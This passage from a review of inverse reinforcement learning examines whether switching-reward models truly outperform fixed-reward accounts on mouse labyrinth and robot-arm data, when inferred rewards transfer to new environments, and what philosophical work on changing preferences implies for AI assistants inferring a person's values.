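Sheng and colleagues first tested PRISM on their simulated frustrated agent, whose switching they call "strictly non-Markovian". This is true only if the state leaves out the frustration counter. The chance of switching stops rising when the counter reaches 6, so seven counter values are enough. With 25 squares and two modes, there are $25\times2\times7=350$ augmented states, and the current one contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. The simulation therefore shows that a network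 can learn to track a missing state variable, but not that the agent's switching requires unlimited memory.

PRISM had the highest held-out score on 1,024 simulated trajectories, but the memoryless switching model of Zhu and colleagues came close. Sheng and colleagues also measured how far behavior based on each method's recovered reward fell short under the true reward. They write that PRISM had the smallest error for both of the agent's goals, but for the goal of reaching the destination, their table gives an error of 2.06 for a single reward and 2.40 for PRISM. For the goal of giving up, the errors were 6.74 for a single reward and 5.60 for PRISM.

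They then fitted PRISM to the same 238 labyrinth trajectories that Ke and colleagues used, and to recordings of a robot arm. The table shows the average held-out log-likelihood per step for different numbers of rewards.

| Rewards | Mice in the labyrinth | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.871 | −2.522 |
| 2 | −0.760 | −1.813 |
| 3 | −0.646 | −1.430 |
| 4 | −0.587 | −1.166 |
| 5 | −0.546 | −0.969 |
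| 6 | −0.521 | −0.824 |

With three rewards, PRISM scored −0.65 on the labyrinth and S-2 scored −0.73. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 52 percent and 48 percent for the mouse's actual move, compared with 42 percent for a single reward.

The first two figures may not be comparable, because PRISM's network receives the current action as well as the current place. It can therefore use the mouse's move to choose the mode that is then used to predict that move. Suppose that a mouse at a junction turns left 90 percent of the time in water mode and right 90 percent of the time in home mode, and that nothing in its past shows which mode it is in. A forecast made without seeing the turn should give each direction a probability of 0.5, for a score of −0.69. A network that receives the turn as input can put all its weight on water mode after a left turn and on home mode after a right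 turn. It then gives whichever turn the mouse made a probability of 0.9, and the score rises to −0.11 although the model has predicted nothing. These values are not a valid forecast, because the probabilities for left and right add up to 1.8.

Training encourages this shortcut, since the network learns to match mode weights that already take the current action into account. The paper gives no formula for the held-out score. If Sheng and colleagues computed it with the network's weights, PRISM's scores are too high by an unknown amount, and the error could grow with the number of modes. The score for a single reward is unaffected, because there is only one mode to choose. Training does not always produce the shortcut. When Sheng and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with a Transformer, another kind of neural network, three rewards scored −0.871 on the labyrinth, the same as one. Giving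 the network the previous action instead of the current one would show whether the shortcut inflated the scores.

Even without this problem, the comparison would not isolate the benefit of a recurrent network. Sheng and colleagues compared PRISM only with the two-place version of SWIRL, although Ke and colleagues had found that longer windows predict better. PRISM and SWIRL also estimate rewards differently. The memoryless model of Zhu and colleagues would have been the most informative alternative to test, because it finds rewards with much the same technique as PRISM, but the labyrinth comparison does not include it.

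The robot recordings come from BridgeData V2, in which people steer a robot arm by remote control. Sheng and colleagues sorted the camera images into 2,048 states and the movements into 32 actions. With four modes, PRISM divided the demonstrations into approaching or departing, grasping, carrying and idling, without using labels. The researchers take the results as a sign that artificial agents switch goals too, although a person chose every movement. It's also unclear whether the person's goal changed. Someone who wants to put a cup on a shelf has to approach it, grasp it and carry it, and a single reward for the cup being on the shelf would explain all three phases if the state includes where the cup is and whether the arm is holding it.

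The number of goals also depends heavily on the analyst. Zhu and colleagues chose two modes for the thirsty labyrinth mice, using a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. Ke and colleagues chose three for simplicity, although the fit improved up to four, where the explore mode split into two similar ones. Sheng and colleagues also chose three, although their scores were still rising at six. For the robot data, they showed four modes because with five or more the segments became too short to interpret. They say that adding modes beyond the true number can keep raising the likelihood.

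### The missing rival

In the labyrinth comparisons, the single reward depends on the mouse's location and action, but not on its thirst, its recent locations or the port's timer. This is the weakest version of the fixed-reward account, since no one who holds that account believes a mouse wants water equally before and after a drink.

A single reward over location would lose to a switching model even if the mouse had one fixed reward that also depended on thirst. Suppose the mouse turns toward the water 90 percent of the time when thirsty, 30 percent when not and 60 percent overall. A single reward over location predicts the overall rate every time and scores −0.67 on average, while a model that is given the mouse's thirst scores −0.47. If thirst lasts long enough, a switching model can infer it from earlier turns and score almost as well, beating the single reward by up to 0.20 even though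 the mouse's reward never changes. In Sheng and colleagues' labyrinth comparison, S-2 beat the single reward by 0.14.

Ke and colleagues say that all four variants did better than the single reward in their simulation, and that this indicates more than one hidden mode. The simulated agent did have more than one mode, but the same result in mice indicates only that something unrecorded persists over time. Wang and colleagues write that no single reward could adequately capture the labyrinth mice's competing motives. Their main labyrinth analysis assumed several rewards, because they divided the recordings into water seeking, home seeking and exploration before fitting a reward to each part.

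The closest thing to a fair test is Zhu and colleagues' analysis of a different experiment, in which nine thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. The water moved to the other spout once a mouse had completed at least 20 trials and was choosing correctly 75 percent of the time. Zhu and colleagues defined the state as the mouse's choices and their outcomes over the last few trials, so even their single-reward model had some memory. That model predicted best when the state covered three trials. Models with several rewards over the same three-trial state predicted substantially better. In the model with three modes, the mice chose correctly on 86 percent of trials in the mode the researchers named "exploitation", 64 percent in "disengaged" and 56 percent in "exploration".

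This is better evidence for switching than the labyrinth comparisons, because the single-reward model used the same information as the models it was compared with. But the state includes only the last three trials. After a failed lick, it is the same for a mouse that had just won twice in a row as for one that had won twenty times, although the second mouse has more reason to be surprised. The state also leaves out how much water the mouse has drunk. A mouse that has drunk enough might stop choosing carefully, and a switching model would classify it as disengaged. Zhu and colleagues could have added this variable without new measurements by counting the earlier successful trials.

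Windows longer than three trials overfitted the data. Each trial has four possible combinations of choice and outcome, so a window of five trials has 1,024 possible histories. The 64 sessions contain about 5,600 trials, or fewer than six per history on average. A running total of water drunk would cover the whole session with far fewer states.

Zhu and colleagues' labyrinth score for their own method is somewhat too favorable, because they ran the method from ten random starting points and kept the run that scored best on the test data. For Dynamic IRL, the rival method with drifting weights, they used settings that its creators had published.

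A brief search found no study that fits a single reward to an animal's behavior with thirst, or the time since its last drink, included in the state. Existing models that include bodily need in the state usually start with a specified reward and produce behavior from it. For example, *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) describes a simulated agent whose policy depends on both its internal state and its surroundings. Its designers specify the need and the reward, and the agent learns how to behave. Ke and colleagues cite work that used IRL to find different strategies in fed and unfed worms. That work compares two conditions but does not follow one animal as its hunger changes.

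The labyrinth recordings would allow such a study because they include the time of every drink. Dividing the time since the last drink into ten ranges would give $127\times10=1{,}270$ augmented states, about as many as the 1,257 possible runs of three places that SWIRL can already handle. A reward over these states could distinguish a mouse that has just drunk from one that last drank an hour ago, and a mouse at a port in its time-out from one at a port that is ready. The recordings would also allow fitting a single reward with a window of recent places, which Ke and colleagues did not include among their models. Shehab and colleagues fitted one reward machine to labyrinth trips, but their method is designed to find the smallest machine consistent with the mice's choices, not to test whether it predicts new choices better than several rewards would.

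### Why a better prediction is not a better explanation

Suppose that the animal's true probability of taking action $a$ in some situation is $p(a)$ and a model predicts $q(a)$. With enough test data, the model's average score in that situation approaches

$$\sum_a p(a)\log q(a) = \sum_a p(a)\log p(a) \;-\; \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The first term on the right measures how predictable the animal is, and it is the same for every model. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if the predictions equal the true probabilities. A higher score means the model's predictions are closer to the true probabilities on average. The formula contains only probabilities of actions, so the score cannot depend on whether the model derives them from a switching reward, a fixed reward or no reward.

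Observationally equivalent models always get the same score. When two models' scores differ, the better-scoring one may be correct, or it may include a substitute for a variable that both leave out. In the driving and crossing tasks of Kim and colleagues, direct imitation without any reward predicted people's behavior best, but this does not show that people had no goals.

Held-out scores can still count against a particular model. Suppose two models of the labyrinth mice both include thirst, the port's timer and recently visited places in the state, but one has a fixed reward and the other switches between several. If the fixed-reward model predicted the mice's behavior much worse, its supporters would have to name another hidden variable or give up that version of the account. If the two models predicted it about equally well, that would suggest that the modes had mostly reflected changes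 in thirst.

Such a test would still cover only the conditions in the recordings, because the held-out trajectories come from the same maze, with the port in the same place and the same 90-second time-out. Similarly, a taste for shopping and foresight explain the full shopper's purchases equally well, so models based on either would get the same score on any number of held-out shopping trips. Their predictions would differ if the shopper were invited to dinner, since a shopper with foresight would then have less reason to buy food.

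## What each account predicts in a new situation

The full shopper who is invited to dinner shows why researchers want to know an agent's reward as well as its past choices. A policy reflects both what an agent wants and what its surroundings allow, so copying the policy copies both. An agent with the right reward can work out what to do when the surroundings change. Rawat and Rust describe a demonstration in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant. An ant trained by imitation failed completely, while one with a reward learned separately from the effects of its body developed a new crawling gait.

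Economists want the same thing when they predict the effects of an untried policy. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied little, so past sales cannot show directly what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust report that economists estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated alternatives. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on gasoline made most citizens better off, raised more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

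Such predictions depend on having the right reward, and data from one environment leave many rewards open.

### When a reward transfers

The main positive result, which Rawat and Rust cite, is the theorem of Cao and colleagues about two environments. In each environment, the reward equals a known term from the policy plus a term that depends on the unknown values $v$. If the reward is the same in both, we can set the two expressions equal:

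$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi_1(a|s)}{\pi_2(a|s)} = v_2(s)-v_1(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[p_1(s'|s,a)\,v_1(s')-p_2(s'|s,a)\,v_2(s')\big]$$

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, this gives $nk$ equations for $2n$ unknown values. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the optimal policies. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn the theorem into a condition a computer can check. The data determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank $2n-1$. The condition held for all 100 pairs of random environments they tested.

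Data from two environments can also contradict the assumption of a fixed reward, which data from one environment never can. In a grid with 100 places and four actions, there are 400 equations, and 199 of them are enough to find the values, so the other 201 serve as checks. If these checks fail, the reward changed, the recorded state is incomplete, or the agent does not choose by the softmax rule.

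Some predictions need less than this. Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward inferred from two environments correctly predicts behavior in a third if watching the agent there would reveal nothing more about the reward. One environment is enough to predict behavior after an action is removed, provided the other actions still have the same effects. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that the log-policy reward gives the correct differences in value between policies, even though it is usually not the true reward.

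For example, suppose a mouse turns left at a junction 90 percent of the time. The left turn leads to a second junction, where the mouse turns toward water 80 percent of the time, and it never passes either junction twice. If an experimenter blocks the turn toward the water, the log-policy reward gives the second junction a value of $\log 0.2$, or −1.61. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=1$, the mouse should now turn left at the first junction only 68 percent of the time. Every other reward that fits the old data gives the same answer. The effect of opening a new passage is harder to predict, because the old data contain no choices about it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a general version of this limit, which is that behavior carries no information about rewards in situations the agent never reaches.

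The rank condition also assumes that the observer knows both policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example where the condition misleads an observer who knows them only approximately. An agent prefers one of two places, but in both environments its actions have almost no effect on where it goes. The environments pass the rank test, yet a reward with the opposite sign, for an agent that wants to avoid that place, fits the behavior almost as well. Optimizing that reward leads to very poor choices in a third environment where actions do matter.

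Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how different two environments are by an angle $\theta$, which is zero when the rank condition fails. Their upper bound on the transfer error is proportional to $1/\sin^2(\theta/2)$, so halving a small angle roughly quadruples the bound. In a simulated grid with wind from two directions, stronger wind increased the angle and improved transfer to new conditions.

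*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) directly compared rewards with copied policies. Each method received 100 demonstrations by a simulated agent, either all in one environment or spread over ten. The table shows the reward lost in the worst of 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100. The ten training environments differed from each other to a similar degree in one set and unevenly in the other.

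| What the method learned | Even differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Policy, ten environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Reward, ten environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, environments chosen for information | 2.86 | 12.63 |

A reward learned in one environment did slightly worse than a copied policy. In the even set, most of the improvement came from the variety of environments, since that variety helped policies nearly as much as rewards. In the uneven set, rewards had a clear advantage only when the program chose which environments to use.

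In another test with 100 random mazes, the program often chose mazes in which the agent could not reach any goal. The agent then wandered evenly through the maze, which showed that no other place was worth more than the rest. An experimenter could similarly close the water port to learn what else a mouse values in the labyrinth.

### When part of the state is hidden

In all these results, the observer knows the agent's full state. Suppose instead that the observer cannot see whether the mouse from the earlier example is thirsty. The mouse turns toward the water 90 percent of the time when thirsty and 30 percent when not, which gives 60 percent overall if it is thirsty on half its visits. If the port then gives larger drinks and the mouse is thirsty on only a quarter of its visits, the overall figure falls to 45 percent. The corridors still lead to the same places, so no fixed reward over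 location can explain both figures, and the observer might conclude that the mouse's reward has changed.

Adding the hidden variable to the state solves this problem but can still leave the reward ambiguous. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments can determine the reward if part of the state changes independently of the agent and the rest of the state. Any bonus that depends only on that part can be added to the reward without changing the agent's behavior, because the agent receives the bonus whatever it does.

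If a mouse's modes switch with fixed probabilities, its choices don't affect the switching, so observers cannot learn from those choices whether being in water mode is more rewarding than being in home mode. This affects predictions only once the mouse gains some control over its modes, because a mouse that plans for them would then try to be in the more rewarding one. Thirst is different because the mouse already changes it by drinking.

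Data can be enough to predict behavior in a new situation even when they don't determine the reward. In one simulation by Rolland and colleagues, wind blew an agent around a grid. They could not determine the reward however many wind patterns they used, but four patterns were enough to predict behavior under any other. They also modeled a company that invests while its productivity varies on its own. Data from two levels of variability did not determine the reward but were enough to predict investment at a third. When they assumed the reward depended on only three known features, such as sales and the cost of investment, the same data determined it exactly.

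### Three changes to the labyrinth

The predictions in this section follow from simple versions of the four accounts, not from experiments. When the maze itself changes, they apply to a mouse that has learned about the change.

In the switching version, water mode rewards being at the port's location. The mouse can leave this mode only at that location, with probability 0.5 per step, and returns to it from the cage with a fixed probability. In the fixed-reward version, a drink supplies 2 units of water, and its reward is the resulting drop in squared thirst. The state includes the port's timer. The two-place window rewards entering the port from the corridor. The reward machine rewards a visit to the port when the machine is in its "port ready" node.

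| Change | Switching rewards | Thirst and timer | Two-place window | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No 90-second limit | Same short visits | Several drinks, then a long absence | Same behavior as before | Depends on how it detects "ready" |
| Water beforehand | Same trips | No trips until thirst returns | Same trips | Same trips |
| Port moved | Goes to the old place | Goes to the new port | Goes to the old place | Goes to the new port |

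**Removing the 90-second limit.** The fixed-reward account predicts that a mouse 10 units short of water will take five drinks in a row and then leave, because those drinks have rewards of 36, 28, 20, 12 and 4, and a sixth would have a reward of −4. If the mouse used to take one drink per visit, it now needs a fifth as many visits to get the same amount of water.

The switching and window versions include neither the timer nor the drinks, so they predict no change. With the explore-mode reward that Ke and colleagues inferred for leaving the port, the mouse would even leave while there was still water.

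The reward machine's prediction depends on what returns it to "port ready" after a drink. If it returns when the time-out ends, it is now always ready. The mouse gets a reward at every step and never has a reason to leave, because the machine doesn't represent satiation. If the machine instead counts 90 seconds after each drink, the mouse keeps its old schedule. Nobody could have told these two machines apart in the original maze, because they gave identical rewards as long as the time-out lasted 90 seconds.

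**Giving the mouse water beforehand.** For a mouse that is $h$ units short, a drink is worth $h^2-(h-2)^2=4h-4$. Suppose a trip to the port subtracts 16 from the reward and the mouse considers only the next drink. At 10 units short, a drink is worth 36 and the mouse goes. If the experimenter gives it enough water to leave it 2 units short, a drink is worth 4 and the mouse stays away until it is 5 units short, which takes an hour if it loses a unit every 20 minutes. The other three accounts predict that the mouse makes trips from the start.

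This change cannot rule out switching rewards in general, because an analyst could let the probability of entering water mode depend on thirst. The recordings of Rosenberg and colleagues don't settle this either, because the mice with water in their cage got none from the port.

If the water port is moved, the predictions depend mostly on whether the analyst attached the reward to a place or to the water. The switching and window versions attach it to places, so they predict that the animal will still visit a dead end that is now dry. The thirst version rewards drinking wherever it happens. The reward machine responds to the event "at the port", so the analyst only has to change which place is labelled as the port.

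An analyst using switching rewards could move the water reward to the new port by hand, but the switching probabilities would still be tied to the old port. The mouse leaves water mode only at the old port, so the model predicts that it will stay at the new port forever. Even with a 1 percent chance per step of leaving water mode elsewhere, it would stay for about 100 steps instead of two. Switching probabilities that depend on features, as in the taxi model of Nguyen and colleagues, avoid this problem only if the features have the same effect in the new environment.

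### Mistakes that the original maze hides

A fixed reward over a richer state fails when the analyst is wrong about how the hidden part of the state changes. Suppose a drink reduces thirst at once in one model and after ten minutes in another. If a mouse never visits the port more than once in ten minutes, both models can fit its visits equally well. If the time-out is then removed, the first model predicts that the mouse will stop after five drinks. The second predicts that it will take about 120, because it will drink every five seconds until the first drink takes effect. Both models have the same reward, so knowing the reward perfectly would not prevent the error.

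A short window fails when recent places stop being a good guide to the more distant past. In the original maze, a mouse that enters the port from the corridor may usually have been away for several minutes, so arriving from the corridor is a reasonable sign that the port is ready. If the experimenter shuts the mouse in the port and the last stretch of corridor, it can enter the port every few seconds. The window model still assigns the full reward to each entry, although the port is almost always dry.

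Two different reward machines can give the same rewards in one environment because some sequences of events never happen there. Shehab and colleagues therefore define policy equivalence relative to a particular environment. Suppose a night guard works in three rooms in a row, A, B and C, and the only way into B is through A. One machine gives a reward for entering C after B, and another gives it for entering C after A and then B. Every guard who reaches B has already been in A, so the two machines always give the same rewards. If someone then adds an outside door to B, a guard with the first machine can earn the reward by entering through that door and going straight on to C, while a guard with the second still has to visit A first.

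### The cost of a wrong model of choice

The analyst can also be wrong about how the agent turns its reward into actions, for example by assuming that it plans for changes of mode when it does not. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say it is well known that the standard models of choice are wrong in most applications, and work out which errors each model can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that many models cannot guarantee a sound inference given even a tiny error in the observed policy, the discount factor or the transition probabilities.

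A small error in the discount factor can lead to a large error in predicted choices. Suppose the agent's discount factor is 0.91 but the analyst assumes 0.90. Even if the analyst knows the true value of every state, the inferred reward for each action will be off by 0.01 times the value of the state it leads to. If two actions lead to states whose values differ by 1,000, the error in comparing them is 10. With $\lambda=1$, a difference of 10 multiplies the odds between two actions by about 22,000. Such errors might not show up in the original environment, where the analyst can reproduce the observed choices by using the same wrong discount factor.

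This is a worst case, and a limit on the size of the rewards would rule it out. Villin and colleagues assume such a limit and a reward that is linear in known features. They find that if the agent is not quite optimal, the additional transfer error is proportional to the reward it loses. On these assumptions, wrongly treating an agent as a planner adds little error if the agent would gain little by planning, but a lot if it regularly arrives at a closed port thirsty because it did not drink beforehand.

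Skalse and Abate nonetheless expect that guaranteeing accurate inferences in practice will be very difficult, perhaps prohibitively so. Their results concern guarantees, so they do not show how large the error usually is. Their earlier paper mentions reducing the error by adding detail to the model by hand or by learning the model of choice from data. Both require the analyst to estimate more from the same recordings.

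### More flexibility means less data for each part

Ke and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues used the same 238 labyrinth trajectories, which contain 119,000 steps. A mouse can make 379 different moves between places, counting staying put as a move. The table shows how many reward values each account needs if every move has its own value, and the average number of steps available per value.

| Reward | Values | Steps per value |
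|---|---|---|
| One reward over location | 379 | 314 |
| Reward machine with two nodes | 758 | 157 |
| Three modes | 1,137 | 105 |
| Two-place window | 1,257 | 95 |
| Three modes with a two-place window | 3,771 | 32 |
| Ten levels of thirst | 3,790 | 31 |

The averages overstate how much data there is for each estimate, because the mice visited some places much more than others and the switching models also have to estimate when the modes change. The network that Sheng and colleagues use to assign modes has about 50,000 adjustable parameters with four modes, or one for every 2.4 steps. For the labyrinth, they added penalties for rapid switching, which restrict what the network can learn.

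Assumptions about what thirst affects can reduce these numbers. If it affects only the reward for drinking, the model in the last row needs one value for each of the 379 moves and ten for a drink at different levels of thirst, or 389 values with about 306 steps for each. The estimates are then almost as precise as those for a single reward over location, but they will be wrong if a thirsty mouse also explores differently. Switching models can likewise need less data if their modes share features.

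Recording for longer in the same maze adds steps to every row of the table, but spreading the same amount of recording over different environments is often better. In simulations by Villin and colleagues, the reward learned from 100 demonstrations across ten evenly different environments had about a sixth of the transfer loss of the reward learned from 100 demonstrations in one. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) prove that if an observer can choose any environment, the number of environments needed can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of states.

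But an animal has to learn each new environment. The labyrinth mice needed about ten drinks before they could navigate efficiently to the port, and they could drink only once every 90 seconds, so this took at least 13 minutes. An analyst using recordings from this period would also have to model what the mouse knew.

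## What each account implies about what a person values

Someone who acts on another person's behalf, such as a doctor, a friend or an AI assistant, needs to know what that person values as well as what they will do next. Suppose a man with a heart condition has eaten soup at the same canteen for years, and today he orders a burger. An observer who records only his orders could explain the change in at least five ways.

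| Explanation | What changed | What a colleague should order for him next week |
|---|---|---|
| Satiation: he has had soup for dinner four nights in a row | His recent meals, which are part of the state | Soup |
| Changed belief: his doctor has told him that his heart is healthy again | His belief, which is part of the state | A burger, unless the doctor is wrong |
| Habit: the canteen had no soup for a month, and he still asks for a burger without thinking | The memory in his policy | Whatever he picks after reading the menu |
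| Lapse: he skipped breakfast, the burger smelled good, and he regretted it by two o'clock | His hunger, which made him choose badly | Soup |
| Changed conviction: he has decided that he would rather enjoy his food than live as long as possible | His reward function | A burger |

A longer record would help identify satiation and lapses, because they pass, but a belief, a habit or a conviction can last for years. A switching-reward model could describe all five cases as a switch from a soup mode to a burger mode, although only the changed conviction is clearly a change in his values. The fixed-reward view has the opposite weakness, since even in that case Stigler and Becker would look for a change in prices or in his stock of experience.

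### Preferences that change without new information

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?!*, distinguish fundamental preferences, which concern fully described outcomes, from derived preferences, which concern the actions that might lead to them. They write that in the standard theory of rational choice, only derived preferences can change, and only because the person learns something about what the actions lead to. The man who hears good news from his doctor fits this theory. He weighs health against taste as he always did, but he now thinks a burger will do him less harm.

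Dietrich and List argue that fundamental preferences can change too. Someone who has had gallstones, for example, may start choosing food by whether it is healthy and stop caring whether it tastes rich. In their model, a person focuses on a set $M$ of properties at any given time and compares two options $x$ and $y$ only by those properties:

$$x \succsim_M y \iff \{P\in M : x \text{ has } P\} \,\geq\, \{P\in M : y \text{ has } P\}$$

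The symbol $\succsim_M$ means "is at least as good as, when the person focuses on $M$". The relation $\geq$ on the right ranks combinations of properties. Dietrich and List call it the weighing relation, and it stays the same when $M$ changes.

In their example, someone chooses between cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. From best to worst, the person ranks them as sweet and healthy, only healthy, only sweet, and neither. Offered a healthy cake that isn't sweet and a sweet cake that isn't healthy, this person takes the healthy one when thinking about both properties and the sweet one when thinking only about sweetness. The person has learned nothing new about the cakes, and the ranking is the same both times. This is a plausible model of the man who smelled the burger.

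Dietrich and List give several reasons why learning does not explain every such change. A person who learns by Bayes' rule cannot restore a possibility after ruling it out, so learning does not easily explain someone who goes back and forth between two preferences. If every change were learning, people would also have no reason to restrict their own choices. Yet a man fighting an alcohol addiction may refuse to enter a bar because he predicts that the wine will tempt him once he is inside, although he expects to learn nothing there. Finally, the person would need beliefs and preferences about an enormous number of finely described outcomes, which is psychologically implausible.

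Dietrich and List argue that even modest restrictions on attention make a theory of shifting attention testable, though without them it might seem able to explain anything. If people can focus on at most three properties at once, for example, they can sort any set of options into at most $2^3=8$ levels of preference. To predict particular choices, an analyst also has to say which properties people focus on in each situation.

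Dietrich and List also show that their model has an equivalent version in which the person's preferences over options *as the person perceives them* stay fixed, and a change of situation changes the perception. They say that the choice between the two versions is partly a matter of interpretation and that psychological evidence may be needed to settle it. Whether a fundamental preference has changed therefore depends on what we count as an outcome. The man who is tired of soup has changed his preference if "soup" is one outcome, but not if "soup for the fifth day in a row" is a separate outcome.

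### How finely we may divide outcomes

The philosopher John Broome pointed out in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that dividing outcomes this way can go too far. Mamou (2018) reconstructs the argument in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. The argument concerns Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These circular preferences violate transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.

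Maurice can defend himself. Staying home when the alternative is mountaineering makes him look like a coward, he says, and staying home when the alternative is Rome does not. If we count these as two outcomes, the circle becomes a consistent ranking:

$$\text{home (not Rome)} \succ \text{Rome} \succ \text{mountaineering} \succ \text{home (not mountaineering)}$$

His explanation is reasonable, but anyone could defend seemingly inconsistent choices the same way. If every difference in circumstances creates a new outcome, no pattern of choices can violate transitivity. Broome calls this the emptiness problem. IRL has the same problem when an analyst puts a person's whole history into the state, because for any behavior there is then a fixed reward that makes it optimal.

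Broome suggests two remedies. One is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. The other is to allow any distinction but require people to be indifferent between them unless the difference justifies a preference. Under either rule, "soup for the fifth day in a row" can differ in value from "soup", but "soup on a Tuesday" normally cannot. Maurice is consistent only if avoiding the appearance of cowardice is a good reason to go mountaineering.

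Both remedies require a view about what it is rational to care about. That is hard to accept for anyone who agrees with the philosopher David Hume that people may want whatever they like as long as their preferences are consistent. Mamou discusses an alternative from Dreier (1996), who thinks that Broome's rules constrain people too much. Dreier would ask Maurice to imagine choosing between mountaineering and staying home without looking cowardly. If Maurice would stay home, his explanation is sincere. This choice is purely hypothetical, so no recording of his behavior could contain it.

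Mamou objects that people with good reasons can fail this test. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for her the odd choice is the one between home and Rome. She loves both skiing and Rome, but she gets homesick in Rome if she could have stayed home. She has no reason to prefer staying home to mountaineering in Dreier's imagined choice, yet her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's.

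Mamou's own objection to Broome is that decision theory takes the description of a problem, including its outcomes, as given and assumes that the description covers everything the person cares about. Maurice is irrational if the three-outcome description is complete but not if the four-outcome description is, and he can't claim that both are complete. Transitivity therefore still has content, but we need a separate theory of how to describe choices.

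This is a fair defense of decision theory, but it doesn't help an observer, who has to choose a description. The observer can at least test Maurice's explanation. If Maurice cares about looking like a coward, he should prefer to stay home when nobody will know that he turned down the mountains. If he still goes mountaineering, his explanation was wrong or incomplete. The test works only if the observer doesn't then add another outcome to explain his choice.

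### Habit, value or bias

The man who asks for a burger out of habit raises a different problem, because his choices may not reflect his values at all. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what happens when an observer does not know how rational a person is. They describe the person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy $\pi$ perfectly and has to find a pair for which

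$$p(R)=\pi$$

We can pair any reward function $R$ with a planner that ignores its input and always returns the observed policy $\pi$. Behavior alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Consider someone who always lights a cigarette after coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three simple pairs that fit any policy, and for the smoker they amount to the following:

- The smoker values a cigarette after coffee and does what gives the most immediate reward.
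- The smoker values nothing and acts from pure habit.
- The smoker hates smoking after coffee and always does whatever is worst.

All three predict exactly the same behavior. Observing the smoker in more environments does not help tell them apart, because a planner can specify what the smoker does in each one. Cao and colleagues prove that two different environments can reveal the reward, but their theorem assumes we already know that the agent is a softmax planner. Without any assumption about the planner, an AI that tried to help could do great harm, because for any policy it followed, some reward function would make its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

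Armstrong and Mindermann show that favoring simple pairs does not eliminate the absurd ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Since applying $p$ to $R$ produces the policy, a program for any pair cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The three pairs above add only a line or two to that program, so they are among the simplest. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds very little, so a sensible account of a person is about as simple as one in which the person wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

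A sensible account is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the person's biases in detail. For example, in one cited experiment, seeing the last digits of their own social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim about length is a conjecture supported by examples. The mathematical part of the argument assumes a programming language in which basic operations are short, which is true of ordinary languages.

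The result also covers history-dependent behavior, because the state can include the whole history, so it limits what we can conclude about habits. The earlier test for whether a mouse values alternating its turns was whether it favors a route that lets it alternate. This test assumes that animals plan for what they value but not for their habits. A mouse might value alternation but favor neither route because it fails to look ahead, or favor one only because it has a second habit of starting with a left turn. The distinction may not matter if we only want to predict the mouse, but a friend of the smoker could need it to decide whether to offer a cigarette or hide the pack.

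Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which do not come from the data and concern what people value or how rational they are, such as "people plan for what they value." Nobody has to take the possibility of a self-hating smoker seriously, and people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that they share such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few weak ones will be enough to infer the rest. Carroll and colleagues are less hopeful. They cite a 2019 attempt by Shah and colleagues to learn people's biases and rewards together, and say that this seems hard even under that study's favorable conditions.

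Looking inside the agent could provide evidence that behavior does not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who calls a bet instead of folding. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and have judged from his confident manner that he has the one hand that beats hers. She would call in either case, even though the goals are opposites. If we could read her decision procedure, we could check whether it uses an estimate of who will win based on the cards or one based on her opponent's manner. We would still have to establish which part of her brain represents which estimate.

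### Which of a person's preferences should an assistant serve?

Even if we could solve this problem and knew everything a person wants at each moment, we would still have to decide which wants to serve when they change. Carroll and colleagues study this decision with a *dynamic-reward MDP*, which has a set of possible cognitive states $\theta$, each with its own reward function $R_\theta$. The AI's actions can change both the world's state $s$ and the person's cognitive state $\theta$, according to the transition probabilities $T(s',\theta'|s,\theta,a)$.

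The cognitive state resembles a mode in a switching-reward model, but here each reward function can score any moment, including those when the person is in a different state. A sober person can therefore have a view about what should happen when they are drunk. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

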